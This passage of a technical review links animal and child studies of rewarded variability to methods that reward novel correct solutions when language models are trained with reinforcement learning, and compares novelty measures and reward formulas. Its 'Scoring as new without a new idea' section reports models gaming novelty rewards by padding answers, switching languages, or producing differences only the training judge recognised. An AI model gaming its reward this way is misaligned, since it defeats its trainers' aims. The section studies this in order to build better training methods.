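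Machado (1989, 1992) held the frequency of reward constant while changing how much pigeons had to vary their sequences, and the variety of the sequences changed with the requirement. Grunow and Neuringer (2002) changed both the requirement and the frequency of reward in rats, with a different standard of variety for each of four groups. The experimenters first rewarded every qualifying sequence, then cut rewards to about one a minute and later to about one every five minutes. The standard affected variety more than the frequency of reward did. As rewards became scarcer, the rats under the strictest standard became slightly less varied and those under the loosest standard became slightly more varied.

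*The Influence of Reinforcement on Aspects of Killer Whale Innovation* (Dudzinski, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) studied reward frequency in more natural behaviour, but it was too small to settle much. It compared rewarding every response (continuous reward) with rewarding only some (variable reward) in four killer whales trained to vary their behaviour on a cue. One whale had continuous reward throughout and one had variable reward throughout. The other two had six sessions of continuous reward followed by six of variable reward. The schedule may have affected some measures of creativity, but differences between individual whales may have too. Practice could also explain a change in the two whales that switched, because both did so in the same order.

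### Page and Neuringer's pigeons

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Barry Schwartz concluded that reward could not produce variety. To earn food, his pigeons had to peck each of two keys four times, in a different order from the previous trial. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. The birds often repeated a favourite sequence and earned food on only 36% of trials.

Page and Neuringer (1985) blamed the requirement that the birds peck each key exactly four times. Only 70 of the 256 possible sequences satisfy it, so a bird that pecked at random would usually fail. Without this requirement, their pigeons earned food on more than 90% of trials. But as Nergaard and Holth point out, the percentage of different sequences was almost the same with and without it in one experiment, and higher with it in another. Dropping the requirement mainly increased how often variation earned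 food.

Schwartz's requirement works like a test of correctness. When few attempts are valid, an animal that varies its responses at random misses most rewards, much as an entropy bonus can lower a language model's accuracy on problems with few correct answers. His procedure also let a bird keep earning food for its favourite sequence if it made errors in between. After an error such as LLLLL and a timeout, the favourite sequence earned food again because it differed from the previous trial.

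In a further experiment, Page and Neuringer used eight-peck sequences and raised the lag from 5 to 50. The percentage of different sequences increased until lag 25, then fell slightly by lag 50. Lag 50 is less severe than it sounds, since a pigeon pecking at random would satisfy it on about 82% of trials.

To test whether the higher variety came from the occasional loss of food, Page and Neuringer gave each bird a *yoked* condition, in which the computer replayed the sequence of food and timeouts that the bird had earned earlier by varying, whatever it now pecked. The pigeons varied much less in this condition. Page and Neuringer concluded that variety had increased because food depended on it.

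They also showed that a signal could control whether pigeons varied their behaviour. The birds learned to repeat one fixed sequence under blue lights and to vary their sequences under red ones. When the experimenters swapped the colours, the birds came to vary their sequences under blue and repeat a fixed one under red.

### Does reward teach an animal to vary?

Neuringer and his colleagues regard variability as an *operant dimension*, a feature of behaviour that reward can strengthen, like the force or speed of a peck. On this view, an animal can learn a general tendency to vary its behaviour. They suggest that animals have an internal process that generates unpredictable responses, and that reward can make them use this process more or less. If so, an animal should be able to vary its responses without remembering earlier ones.

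Machado, Barba, and Nergaard and Holth think that reward and extinction acting on many specific responses can explain the same results. Suppose a pigeon on a lag 1 schedule pecks LL and gets food. The food makes LL more likely, so the bird repeats it and gets nothing. LL then weakens until the bird does something else, perhaps RL, which earns food and becomes stronger. At each step, reward strengthens the response that earned it, as it does elsewhere. The responses vary because the schedule keeps changing which of them can earn food. Machado emphasises that such schedules favour rare responses over common ones, and Barba describes this as a continual balancing of their strengths.

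The two accounts predict different behavior just after a new response succeeds. If reward strengthens variation itself, the animal should be more likely to try something different again. If reward strengthens the specific response, the animal should first repeat what worked and vary only when the repeats fail.

Holth tested this with four rats. Each could press one of three levers or poke its nose into an opening, and a response earned water only if the rat had made all three other responses since it last made that one. After many sessions, the rats cycled through the four responses and earned water almost every time. Holth then hung a chain from the ceiling and made pulling it a fifth response. In the session he presents in detail, a rat pulled the chain almost at once and got water. It then pulled the chain several more times, more and more slowly, without getting water. Once the rat had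 made the other four responses, pulling the chain earned water again, and the rat began another burst of pulling. Sixteen sessions later, chain-pulling was mixed in with the other responses, but fewer responses earned water than before Holth added the chain.

This supports the sceptics' account of what a single reward does. It is weaker evidence about what long training on varied tasks might teach, because these rats had learned to rotate through four familiar responses rather than look for new ones.

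The sceptics also argue that the yoked condition isn't an adequate control. A yoked bird gets as many timeouts as before, but it can keep earning food with a single sequence, so nothing consistently discourages that sequence. In the condition that demands variety, every repeated sequence stops producing food for a while. The yoked birds' lower variety therefore shows that the rule matters, but not how it works.

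Delays and alcohol also affect variable behaviour differently from ordinary learned behaviour. Animals usually learn a response less well when its reward is delayed. But when Morris required pigeons to produce a four-peck sequence different from their last two, a two-second pause after each peck raised their success rate from under 32% to about 75%. Alcohol disrupts learned repetition but has little effect on behaviour that is already variable. Neuringer takes such results as evidence that remembering earlier responses interferes with random behaviour. Nergaard and Holth reply that pauses and long sequences make patterns harder to repeat, which would also increase variety.

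Some experiments suggest that a requirement to vary has an effect of its own. Machado (1997) increased the variety of pigeons' sequences just by rewarding switches between the keys. *Mechanisms Underlying Reinforced Behavioral Variability* followed this up and found that pigeons varied their four-peck sequences more when food depended on variation than under a rule that did not directly require it. Hopson, Burt and Neuringer (2002) alternated periods that rewarded varied sequences with periods that rewarded only LLLL, without signaling the change. The rats became more varied when the rule required variety and more repetitive when it required LLLL. If a temporary loss of reward were enough to cause variation, they should have become more varied after every change. Still, Nergaard and Holth could explain this result too, since rewarding LLLL would strengthen LLLL.

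The dispute matters most for responses that have never earned a reward. If animals learn to vary in general, training should help them find such responses, but if they only cycle through particular responses, they should stay within the range already rewarded. Holth cites Neuringer and Jensen, who concede that variation generally stays within that range. But animals sometimes go beyond it. In an experiment by Manabe, Staddon and Cleaveland, budgerigars earned food by making calls that differed from their most recent ones, up to the last three. Most birds modified or recombined calls they already had, but one met the requirement by pecking the wall of the chamber. Neuringer claims in *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* that rewarding variability helps animals and people learn difficult new responses and solve problems, and may contribute to creativity.

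### Paying people to be original

Experiments on people initially gave similar results. Goetz and Baer (1973) rewarded preschool children for each new shape they built with blocks in a session, and the children built a growing variety of shapes. When they were later rewarded for repetition, they kept building the same shape. But the experimenters also gave spoken feedback, so the children may simply have understood what the adults wanted. The same problem affects a 1986 study in which Neuringer trained people to produce random-looking series of two responses. Nergaard and Holth point out that the participants saw graphs of their performance and received advice on how to improve it.

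Other psychologists warned that reward could damage creativity by making an enjoyable task feel like a means to an end. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) promised some preschoolers a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens, which they already enjoyed. One to two weeks later, with no certificate on offer, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no award or a surprise one. Expecting the award seems to have reduced their interest in drawing.

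In a study by Amabile, Hennessey and Grossman (1986), some children agreed to tell a story in return for the chance to use an instant camera. Others also told a story, but used the camera as just another activity. Judges rated the stories of the children who had made the bargain as less creative. Amabile proposed that people are most creative when the task itself interests them, and that expecting a reward draws their attention away from the task.

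Eisenberger and Selbst (1994), in *Does Reward Increase or Decrease Creativity?*, argued that the effect of reward on creativity depends on what is rewarded. In two experiments with 504 schoolchildren, they paid some children for a high degree of divergent thinking (producing many different answers) in a task of making words from letters. These children later drew more original pictures, although they had never been paid for original drawings. Children paid for a low degree of divergent thinking drew less original pictures.

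A small reward for divergent thinking improved the children's later drawings, but a large one did so only when the experimenters kept the money out of sight. This suggests that seeing the money distracted the children from the task.

In one experiment by Cherot, Jones and Neuringer, rats and pigeons had to produce four acceptable sequences to earn each reward. Their behaviour varied more in the first two sequences than in the last two, when the reward was close. Doughty, Giorno and Miller found a stronger effect with larger rewards. A reward can therefore promote variety over many trials while reducing it just before the reward arrives.

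Amabile's and Eisenberger's results are compatible because their studies rewarded different things. The children in Amabile's study earned the camera by telling any story, whereas Eisenberger and Selbst rewarded divergent thinking. Byron and Khazanchi (2012) tested this distinction in a meta-analysis of 60 studies. Rewards that depended on creativity tended to increase it, especially when people received useful feedback and had some choice. Rewards for completing the task or for general performance slightly reduced creativity. Pryor and Chase add that the advantage of rewarding creativity specifically was greatest in complex tasks, where people may become frustrated.

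Dudzinski and colleagues review this literature and conclude that rewards increase human creativity when the reward continues or the task has become valuable in itself. A child who drew only for prizes may stop when the prizes end. A language model receives no training rewards in ordinary use, but its parameters no longer change, so it doesn't lose the rewarded behaviour when the rewards end.

Other findings about people and animals also depend on motives that a model may not have. Amabile's explanation requires interest in the task, and visible money has its effect only if someone anticipates it, whereas in RLVR the score arrives after the attempt is over. Pryor and Chase recommend frequent rewards partly because a dolphin that goes unrewarded for too long may become stressed and give up. A model makes just as many attempts at the next problem even when all its attempts at the previous one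 failed.

Rewarding mere completion may do harm for a second reason, which also applies to models. People tend to produce ordinary solutions more often than original ones, so the reward mostly reinforces ordinary ones, as a correctness reward did with the quadratic formula. A reward for creativity changes this only if the scorer can tell an original solution from a familiar one, which became too difficult for Hou's trainers even with three people watching.

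## Measuring how new a solution is

Hou's trainers compared each of her movements with those of earlier sessions, while the computer in a lag schedule compares each sequence only with the last n. A novelty measure for a language model also needs a reference set, as well as a representation, meaning the features of a solution that are compared, such as its words, output or method. Changing either the reference set or the representation can change whether a solution counts as new.

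### Choosing a reference set

The easiest reference set to obtain is the group of rollouts the model has just produced for the same problem. GRPO generates this group anyway, so the trainer doesn't have to collect or store anything extra. But a small group doesn't reliably show what the model usually does. Suppose a model uses factoring in 10% of its attempts at a problem. About 38% of groups of eight will contain exactly one attempt that uses factoring, and that attempt will look rare even if the model has used factoring thousands of times during training.

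Novelty within a group therefore falls short of even Boden's P-creativity, which requires an idea to be new to whoever has it. The group also contains no information about what people already know, so factoring, a textbook method, scores as high as a method that no mathematician has ever used. That may suit a trainer who only wants to keep factoring from disappearing. Hu and colleagues, who compare solutions in this way, acknowledge that their approach doesn't capture novelty over the course of training or across problems. A model could apply one trick to a hundred problems and have it count as rare each time.

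Comparing a solution with the model's own past attempts comes closer to P-creativity. In *The Past Is Not Past*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) record the model's wrong attempts at each training problem, group similar ones, and penalise a new one more heavily if it falls into a large group. This measures how familiar an error is, but a record of correct attempts could be used in the same way to measure how familiar a method is. They compare attempts by how strongly each layer in the second half of the network favours the first token of the final answer, on the theory that these numbers reflect the reasoning behind it. This takes less computation than comparing the texts.

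Such a record starts only with reinforcement learning, so factoring would count as new the first time it appeared, even though the pretraining data contains many examples of it. The stored numbers also come from earlier versions of the network, so two attempts with the same reasoning may look different only because the network changed between them.

Measuring H-creativity requires a comparison with the human record, which takes a lot of work to collect and is never complete. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) gathered public solutions to competition problems to find out which techniques people had used. Their experiment tested whether models could follow a requested technique, not whether they found a new one. Hu and colleagues collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems, usually three to five for each, and merged those with the same plan. They counted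 how many of these methods a model used correctly in 32 attempts. Their trained model matched the original model on 16 problems and used more of the methods on the other four. On one geometry problem, it used all five methods, while the original model used two.

The trained model clearly used a wider range of methods on those four problems. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained with ordinary RLVR, so it can't isolate the effect of rewarding rarity. It also isn't evidence of H-creativity, because a method that no human had published would not have been counted. Measuring H-creativity would require counting correct solutions that match no known method, and even then the researchers might have overlooked a match, for example in a forum post.

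### Choosing a representation

Consider three short solutions to the quadratic:

- Solution A: "We solve the equation with the quadratic formula, so the roots are 2 and 3."
- Solution B: "Applying the quadratic formula gives 3 or 2."
- Solution C: "We solve the equation by factoring, so the roots are 2 and 3."

A and B use the same method and C uses a different one, so a measure of strategy should place A closer to B than to C.

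One option is to call a solution new if the model gave it a low probability. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every choice of wording lowers it. Suppose a model solves a quadratic equation with the quadratic formula 90% of the time and by factoring 10% of the time. A wordy formula solution that involves ten choices between two equally likely synonyms has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0009. A terse factoring solution with three such choices has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5³, or 0.0125. This measure would therefore rate the formula solution as about 14 times rarer, even though the model uses the formula nine times as often as factoring.

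Another option is to compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The distance between two texts is the fraction of their distinct n-grams that appear in only one of them. With two-word runs, A and C share 9 of 17, so their distance is 8/17, or 0.47. A and B share only 2 of 19, "the quadratic" and "quadratic formula", so their distance is 17/19, or 0.89. This measure puts A and B, which both use the formula, nearly twice as far apart as A and C, even though C uses factoring.

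Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, found the same reversal in language models' solutions to competition problems. Correct solutions to a problem tend to share a lot of text whatever their method, because they restate the conditions and format the answer in the same way. On the median problem, the overlap in words was 61%. But small changes in wording, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to push solutions with the same method farther apart than solutions with different methods.

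This happened with embeddings as well as two-word runs. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, and the usual distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Embeddings can capture that "so" and "therefore" mean the same thing. But A, B and C all concern the same equation and roots, so the method may account for only a small part of each vector. Hu and colleagues warn that two solutions that both use the formula can count as diverse by embedding distance.

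The result also depends on the embedding model. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared essays by people and by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model for meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for language models. With an embedding model for style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for language models. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) found that even two embedding models for meaning can rank datasets differently. Mathematical method is different from both style and meaning. Lee and colleagues tried four more embedding models, including two for computer code, and none solved the problem.

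A program can compare solutions regardless of their wording by running them and checking their intermediate steps, such as computing the discriminant or writing the product (x − 2)(x − 3). Comparing only the outputs would treat factoring and the formula as identical, because A, B and C all return 2 and 3. Comparing steps this way works only if the model writes its solution in a form that a computer can execute.

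A judge model can read ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues give a larger language model all eight solutions and ask it to group them by high-level idea, ignoring variable names, rearranged algebra and length. The judge should put A and B together, but whether it separates C depends on its instructions. Hu and colleagues' instructions list factoring and the quadratic formula as examples of different ideas. Lee and colleagues tell their judge to merge solutions when in doubt, and give calculus, geometry and number theory as examples of different mathematical tools. A judge with those instructions could reasonably put all three solutions in one group, since factoring and the quadratic formula are both algebraic.

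Judges are also expensive. Lee and colleagues paid about $7 to group up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems, which is cheap for a single evaluation, but training requires new groupings at every step. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost for mathematics in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They had a large model label pairs of solutions as equivalent or different, then trained a smaller classifier on those labels, though the classifier can be more accurate than the labels only by luck.

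### The effective number of solution types

Once a measure has sorted solutions into types, the simplest summary is to count the types. But a model that uses three methods equally often is more varied than one that uses the formula 90% of the time and two other methods 5% each. The effective number of types takes these shares into account. It is the exponential of Shannon entropy,

effective number = e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p,

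and p is the share of each type. The result is the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy. For shares of 90%, 5% and 5%,

H = 0.9 × 0.105 + 2 × 0.05 × 2.996 ≈ 0.394,

and e^0.394 is about 1.48. For equal thirds, H is ln 3 and the effective number is exactly 3.

Researchers also use other summaries. d'Aliberti and colleagues use 1/Σp², the inverse Simpson index, which gives rare types less weight. Lee and colleagues estimate how many types would appear among 16 correct solutions, which gives rare types more weight:

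| Summary | Shares of 90%, 5% and 5% | Equal thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 3 | 3 |
| Exponential of Shannon entropy | 1.48 | 3 |
| Inverse Simpson index | 1.23 | 3 |
| Expected types among 16 solutions | 2.12 | 3.00 |

The same uneven model has 1.2 types by one summary and 2.1 by another, so figures from different papers aren't directly comparable. Small samples also add error. Petrov and colleagues compute entropy from at most four correct solutions per problem. The uneven model would use its most common method in all four about 66% of the time, giving a measured entropy of zero.

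### Modes that a program can check

d'Aliberti and colleagues need no judge or embedding, because the verifier in their benchmark, ModeBench, also identifies the "mode", or type, of each correct answer. As well as a graph's colouring, a mode can be the arithmetic expression used in Countdown, ignoring differences such as 3 + 6 and 6 + 3. A Python task asks for a function that returns a factor of each of four numbers, and the mode is the list of factors it returns. In a meal-planning task, the mode is the set of ingredients.

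The algebra task is the closest to the quadratic example because it distinguishes between routes to the same answer. To solve x/2 − 9 = −1, for example, a model can add 9 to both sides to get x/2 = 8 and then double both sides to get x = 16. It can also double both sides first to get x − 18 = −2 and then add 18. The verifier counts these as two modes because they pass through different equations.

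Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also repeat solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues found very little variety in any of the seven leading models they tested, including Claude Opus 5. These models answered 99.1% of questions correctly on the first three difficulty levels, but averaged fewer than 1.5 effective modes on problems with up to 355 known solutions. On average, two of their correct answers to the same problem differed only 23% of the time, compared with 57% for the most varied model with under two billion parameters, which answered only 27% of its questions correctly. More attempts added little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of a set of Python problems 512 times and found between one and four modes, out of several hundred on average.

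The standard prompts ask for exactly one answer and don't request variety, so these results describe what models do by default rather than everything they could produce. Modes also differ from strategies. Lee and colleagues tell their judge to ignore the order of steps, so it would probably merge the two routes to x = 16. Two colourings of a graph may also come from the same procedure. The verifier applies its definition without error, but the definition is narrower than what most people mean by a new idea.

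### Agreement with human judgement

Lee and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-5.2, against people. They took 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems and asked two people per pair whether both solutions used the same approach. The two people agreed on 80% of pairs overall, with 91% agreement in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Lee and colleagues settled the disagreements themselves, and the judge matched the resulting labels on 85% of pairs.

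That figure is higher than the agreement between people, but it combines two very different results. The judge matched 62 of the 64 pairs on which people agreed, so it matched only about 6 of the 16 on which they disagreed, where guessing would have matched about 8. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85% overall, but it matched 57 of the agreed pairs and about 11 of the disputed ones. Judges therefore seem dependable where the difference in method is plain to people. In borderline cases, which probably include many of the more interesting solutions, there may be no settled answer to match. GPT-5.2 also helped choose the problems by picking those for which it identified several distinct approaches, which may have made the test easier for it.

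Simpler measures did worse. Lee and colleagues compared pairs of sets, each containing four solutions, and checked whether each measure gave the higher score to the set with more approaches. Measures based on n-grams and embeddings did reasonably well when one set used a single approach and the other used two, but much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. Such a measure could detect a collapse onto one approach but miss the gradual loss of approaches before it.

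Measures of novelty have been validated even less outside mathematics. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) examines claims that language models all give similar answers to open-ended questions. It notes that a few dimensions of an embedding can dominate the cosine similarity, and that researchers usually set the threshold for "similar" by convention instead of calibrating it against human judgements. Human ratings can also be unreliable. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites work by Tevet and Berant which found that people often confuse how varied a set of texts is with how well written it is. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by showing people only correct solutions and asking a yes-or-no question about method.

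### Scoring as new without a new idea

A measure that is accurate enough for evaluation can still fail as a reward, because training favours whatever raises the score. Li and colleagues tried rewarding the share of a solution's four-word sequences that appear in no other solution in the group. Suppose a solution that uses a formula contains 100 such sequences and 20 of them are unique, for a score of 0.20. If the model adds a rambling remark with 100 unique sequences, the score triples to 120/200, or 0.60, even though the method has not changed.

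In their experiment on mathematics, the model often switched to another language or added reflections on how hard the problem was. Its average pass@1 was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for plain GRPO, although its pass@128 was about a point higher. Token probability can be gamed by the same padding, and also by odd wording. A digression into another topic may shift a solution's embedding.

Lee and colleagues found that a gain in diversity can be mostly cosmetic. They studied DIVER, a training method that can reward correct solutions for sharing little wording with the others. The wording became more varied during training, but 80.6% of the increase came from solutions that used the same approach. On average over three runs, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way used 1.61 approaches in 16 correct solutions, compared with 1.71 after plain GRPO and 2.30 before training. The difference from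 GRPO is within the variation between runs, so the wording reward probably didn't reduce the number of approaches any further than GRPO did, but it didn't prevent the drop either.

Checking behaviour instead of text stops padding from earning a reward, but trivial changes can still earn one. In the Python task, a function that returns 9 instead of 2 as a factor of 18 counts as a new mode, even though it involves no new idea.

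A judge model might seem harder to satisfy with superficial changes. Lee and colleagues tested this by rewarding solutions in small groups, with an open 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, and then measuring the results with GPT-5.2, which had played no part in the training:

| Approaches in 16 correct solutions | Training judge (Qwen) | Independent judge (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 |
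| Plain GRPO | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| GRPO-style training with a judge reward | 1.66 | 1.43 |

Without the judge reward, GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen did. With it, GPT-5.2 counted fewer, and the same reversal occurred with two other versions of the reward. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce differences that only the training judge recognised. This is plausible, but even the training judge's count fell below its starting value in every version. The model may have exploited the judge only slightly, while its range of approaches narrowed mostly for the usual reasons. The experiment used one small model, so a stronger policy or judge could behave differently.

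## Paying more for rare correct solutions

A trainer who can measure novelty, even imperfectly, must still decide how to combine it with correctness in the reward. That choice determines whether an unusual wrong answer can receive a higher reward than a familiar correct one, and whether training still reinforces the familiar correct answer at all.

### Adding, multiplying and gating

Let R be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and let N be a novelty score between 0 and 1. The simplest combined reward is the sum R + λN, where λ sets how much novelty counts. The product R × N gives a wrong answer no reward, however novel it is. A gated reward equals R + λN for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

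| Solution | Added, λ = 0.5 | Added, λ = 2 | Multiplied | Gated, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar (N = 0.1) | 1.05 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Correct, novel (N = 0.9) | 1.45 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Wrong, novel (N = 0.9) | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

When correctness and novelty are added with λ = 2, the novel wrong answer scores 1.8 and the familiar right one scores 1.2. The wrong answer scores higher whenever λ times the difference in novelty is more than 1, which here means a λ above 1.25.

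Keeping λ small prevents that reversal, but it doesn't make addition safe under GRPO. Suppose all four attempts at a hard problem fail, with novelty scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Each attempt's reward is λ times its score. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so λ cancels out. The most unusual failure gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer in a group of four would get. Under multiplication or gating, this group provides no training signal.

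Multiplication has a different weakness, because it cuts the reward for the familiar correct answer to 0.1, barely above that for a wrong one, so a model could partly unlearn its most dependable method. Gating leaves the familiar answer's reward intact, but the bonus can still lower that answer's advantage if the trainer adds the bonus before GRPO compares the attempts.

### Weighting by the size of the strategy cluster

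Uniqueness-Aware RL, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, multiplies too, but it multiplies the advantage instead of the reward. A judge model sorts a problem's rollouts into strategy clusters. If a rollout's cluster contains f rollouts,

weight = 1/f^α, and advantage = weight × GRPO advantage.

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the method is plain GRPO, and at 1 a rollout in a cluster of five has a fifth of the weight of one that is alone in its cluster. The rule resembles the frequency-dependent schedules that rewarded pigeons for their rarest sequences, except that a rollout must also be correct to benefit.

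Take eight attempts at the quadratic. Five use the formula, three of them correctly. One factors correctly, and two fail by methods that appear nowhere else in the group. Half the attempts succeed, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. With α = 1 the advantages are:

| Attempts | Cluster size | GRPO advantage | Weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three by formula, correct | 5 | +1 | +0.2 |
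| Two by formula, wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.2 |
| One by factoring, correct | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Two by unique methods, wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Factoring gets no more weight than it would under GRPO, but the formula gets much less. Dividing by the cluster size makes every cluster count once, however many attempts it contains, so the formula no longer benefits from being sampled more often. An unusual way of exploiting the verifier would also keep its full weight.

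The weight also applies to failures, so a wrong answer reached by a unique method is penalised five times as heavily (−1) as a wrong answer reached by the formula (−0.2). Hu and colleagues note only that incorrect rollouts remain penalised whatever their weight.

This could discourage exploration, because a method that a model has barely practised will usually fail more often than its standard one. Suppose factoring works only a quarter of the time, in groups where about half of all attempts succeed. Attempts to factor then get an average advantage of about 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5. That is no worse than under GRPO, but failures with the formula are now penalised only a fifth as much. The reweighting therefore helps a rare strategy that already works better than average, but does not protect one the model is still learning.

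One argument for the harsher penalty is that many one-off failures probably just come from confused reasoning. If the trainer instead weighted only the correct attempts, the formula's two failures would contribute −2 and its three successes only +0.6, so training would push the model away from a method that works 60% of the time.

### What Uniqueness-Aware RL achieved

Hu and colleagues trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each produced eight rollouts per prompt, and a larger model from the same family clustered them. The training data was 8,523 of the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, along with 7,000 physics questions and 3,000 medical cases.

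Their summary measure, AUC@K, is the area under the pass@k curve, which is roughly the average of pass@1, pass@2 and so on up to pass@K. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUC@256 was:

| Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary RL | Uniqueness-Aware RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
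| MedCaseReasoning, medicine | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model worse on three of the four benchmarks, and the new method reversed the decline on all three. On AIME, the new method's gain over the untrained model is 0.033, or about two of the 60 problems.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the method's lead over the untrained model shrank from 0.026 at AUC@64 to 0.018 at AUC@128 and disappeared at AUC@256. This is what one would expect if training made rare successes more frequent without enabling the model to solve new problems. On AIME, the lead held steady from 64 to 256 attempts, so the result may depend on how far the problems lie beyond the model's existing ability.

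Hu and colleagues also compared their method on Qwen3-8B with two others meant to preserve exploration. DAPO changes how GRPO limits updates and samples problems, while Forking Token concentrates updates on the few tokens where the model's predictions are most uncertain. On Humanity's Last Exam, the new method scored 0.217 at AUC@64, against 0.201 for DAPO and 0.205 for Forking Token. At AUC@128, the three were within 0.006 of each other. Most of the evidence that strategy clusters outperform simpler remedies therefore comes from moderate numbers of attempts.

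### Multiplying before taking the average

In Darling, the method of Li and colleagues, the reward itself is a response's quality multiplied by its diversity. A trained classifier labels pairs of responses as equivalent or different, and a response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it. In their example, the request is for a short joke about programming, and two of the four responses play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these two differs from two of the other three responses, so its diversity is 2/3, while each of the remaining jokes differs from all three and scores 3/3.

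Li and colleagues multiply quality by diversity because the two are on different scales, and one could dominate a sum. They then subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, because they say dividing amplifies noise when rewards take many values.

Multiplying the reward by the rarity weight before subtracting the group mean ensures that unusual failures are penalized no more than ordinary ones. In the group of eight, each formula attempt differs from three of the other seven, so a correct one earns 3/7, or 0.43. Factoring earns 1 and every wrong attempt earns 0. The mean is 0.29, so the advantages are +0.14 for each correct formula attempt, +0.71 for factoring and −0.29 for each of the four failures. Factoring still gets five times the advantage of a correct use of the formula.

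Rewarding rare solutions can penalize common ones even when they are correct. If all eight attempts are correct and seven use the formula, each of those seven earns 1/7, which is below the mean of 0.25, so training makes those correct solutions less likely. If the classifier puts all eight attempts, right and wrong, in one class, every diversity score is zero. Correctness then has no effect on rewards in that group unless the trainer sets a minimum for the diversity factor.

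Li and colleagues' most detailed results concern open-ended requests, for which a reward model supplied the quality score. They trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and counted distinct responses with NoveltyBench, a test of variety. Win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model compares answers:

| Model and training | Win rate | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
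| Llama 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B, Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B, Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

GRPO cut the variety of the smaller model's responses by more than half, and Darling restored it while raising the win rate further. With another version of GRPO, which gave higher rewards to responses the model assigned a low probability, the smaller model produced only 3.53 distinct responses. Grouping responses by meaning therefore worked better than using their probability, at least for open-ended requests.

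One of the paper's examples suggests a side effect. A user asks which shop to try first for a leather wallet, and wants a single suggestion without the reasoning. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it named three different shops in four answers, but it added a long justification to each answer, which the user had asked it to leave out.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters on 10,000 competition math problems. They report higher pass@1 and pass@k than with GRPO. The test competitions were released around the same time as the models, so the models' training data is less likely to have included the answers.

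### A bonus that only correct answers can earn

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, use a gated bonus. They compute an embedding of each correct solution and compare it with the other correct solutions in its group and with the six most recent correct solutions to the same problem. For a correct solution,

bonus = 1 − highest cosine similarity to any of these,

and for a wrong one the bonus is 0. If the nearest earlier solution has a similarity of 0.95, the bonus is 0.05. Because the comparison covers earlier solutions as well as the current group, a method stops looking new soon after the model starts repeating it.

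The bonus enters after GRPO has normalized the rewards:

final advantage = GRPO advantage + γ × bonus.

Whether the trainer adds the bonus before or after normalization matters most when every attempt succeeds. Suppose all six attempts at an easy problem are correct, and five earn a bonus of 0.05 while the sixth earns 0.30. If the trainer added the bonuses before normalization, dividing by the standard deviation would inflate the difference, giving the sixth solution an advantage of +2.24 and the other five correct solutions −0.45 each. A difference of 0.001 would produce the same advantages as a difference of 0.25, so a trivial change of wording could determine the whole update. If the trainer adds the bonuses after normalization with γ = 1, they remain +0.05 and +0.30.

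In a group with both right and wrong answers, adding the bonus first would also increase the standard deviation and so shrink the effect of correctness. Adding the bonus last ensures that a correct answer always ranks above a wrong one.

ExTra has a second component for problems on which all six attempts fail. It takes the partial solution with the lowest average token entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and has the model continue from it in a later batch. To test this idea, Hu, Jia and colleagues sampled 16 continuations from each of 600 partial solutions. Lower entropy was associated with more successes, but the correlation within a problem was weak (−0.229).

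Averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B show how much each component contributed:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Restarts only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Both | 52.0% | 73.2% |

The novelty bonus accounts for most of the gain. Restarts alone slightly reduced pass@16, perhaps because they kept returning the model to similar partial solutions. On a second small model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method raised pass@1 by only 1.0 point and pass@16 by 2.6 points.

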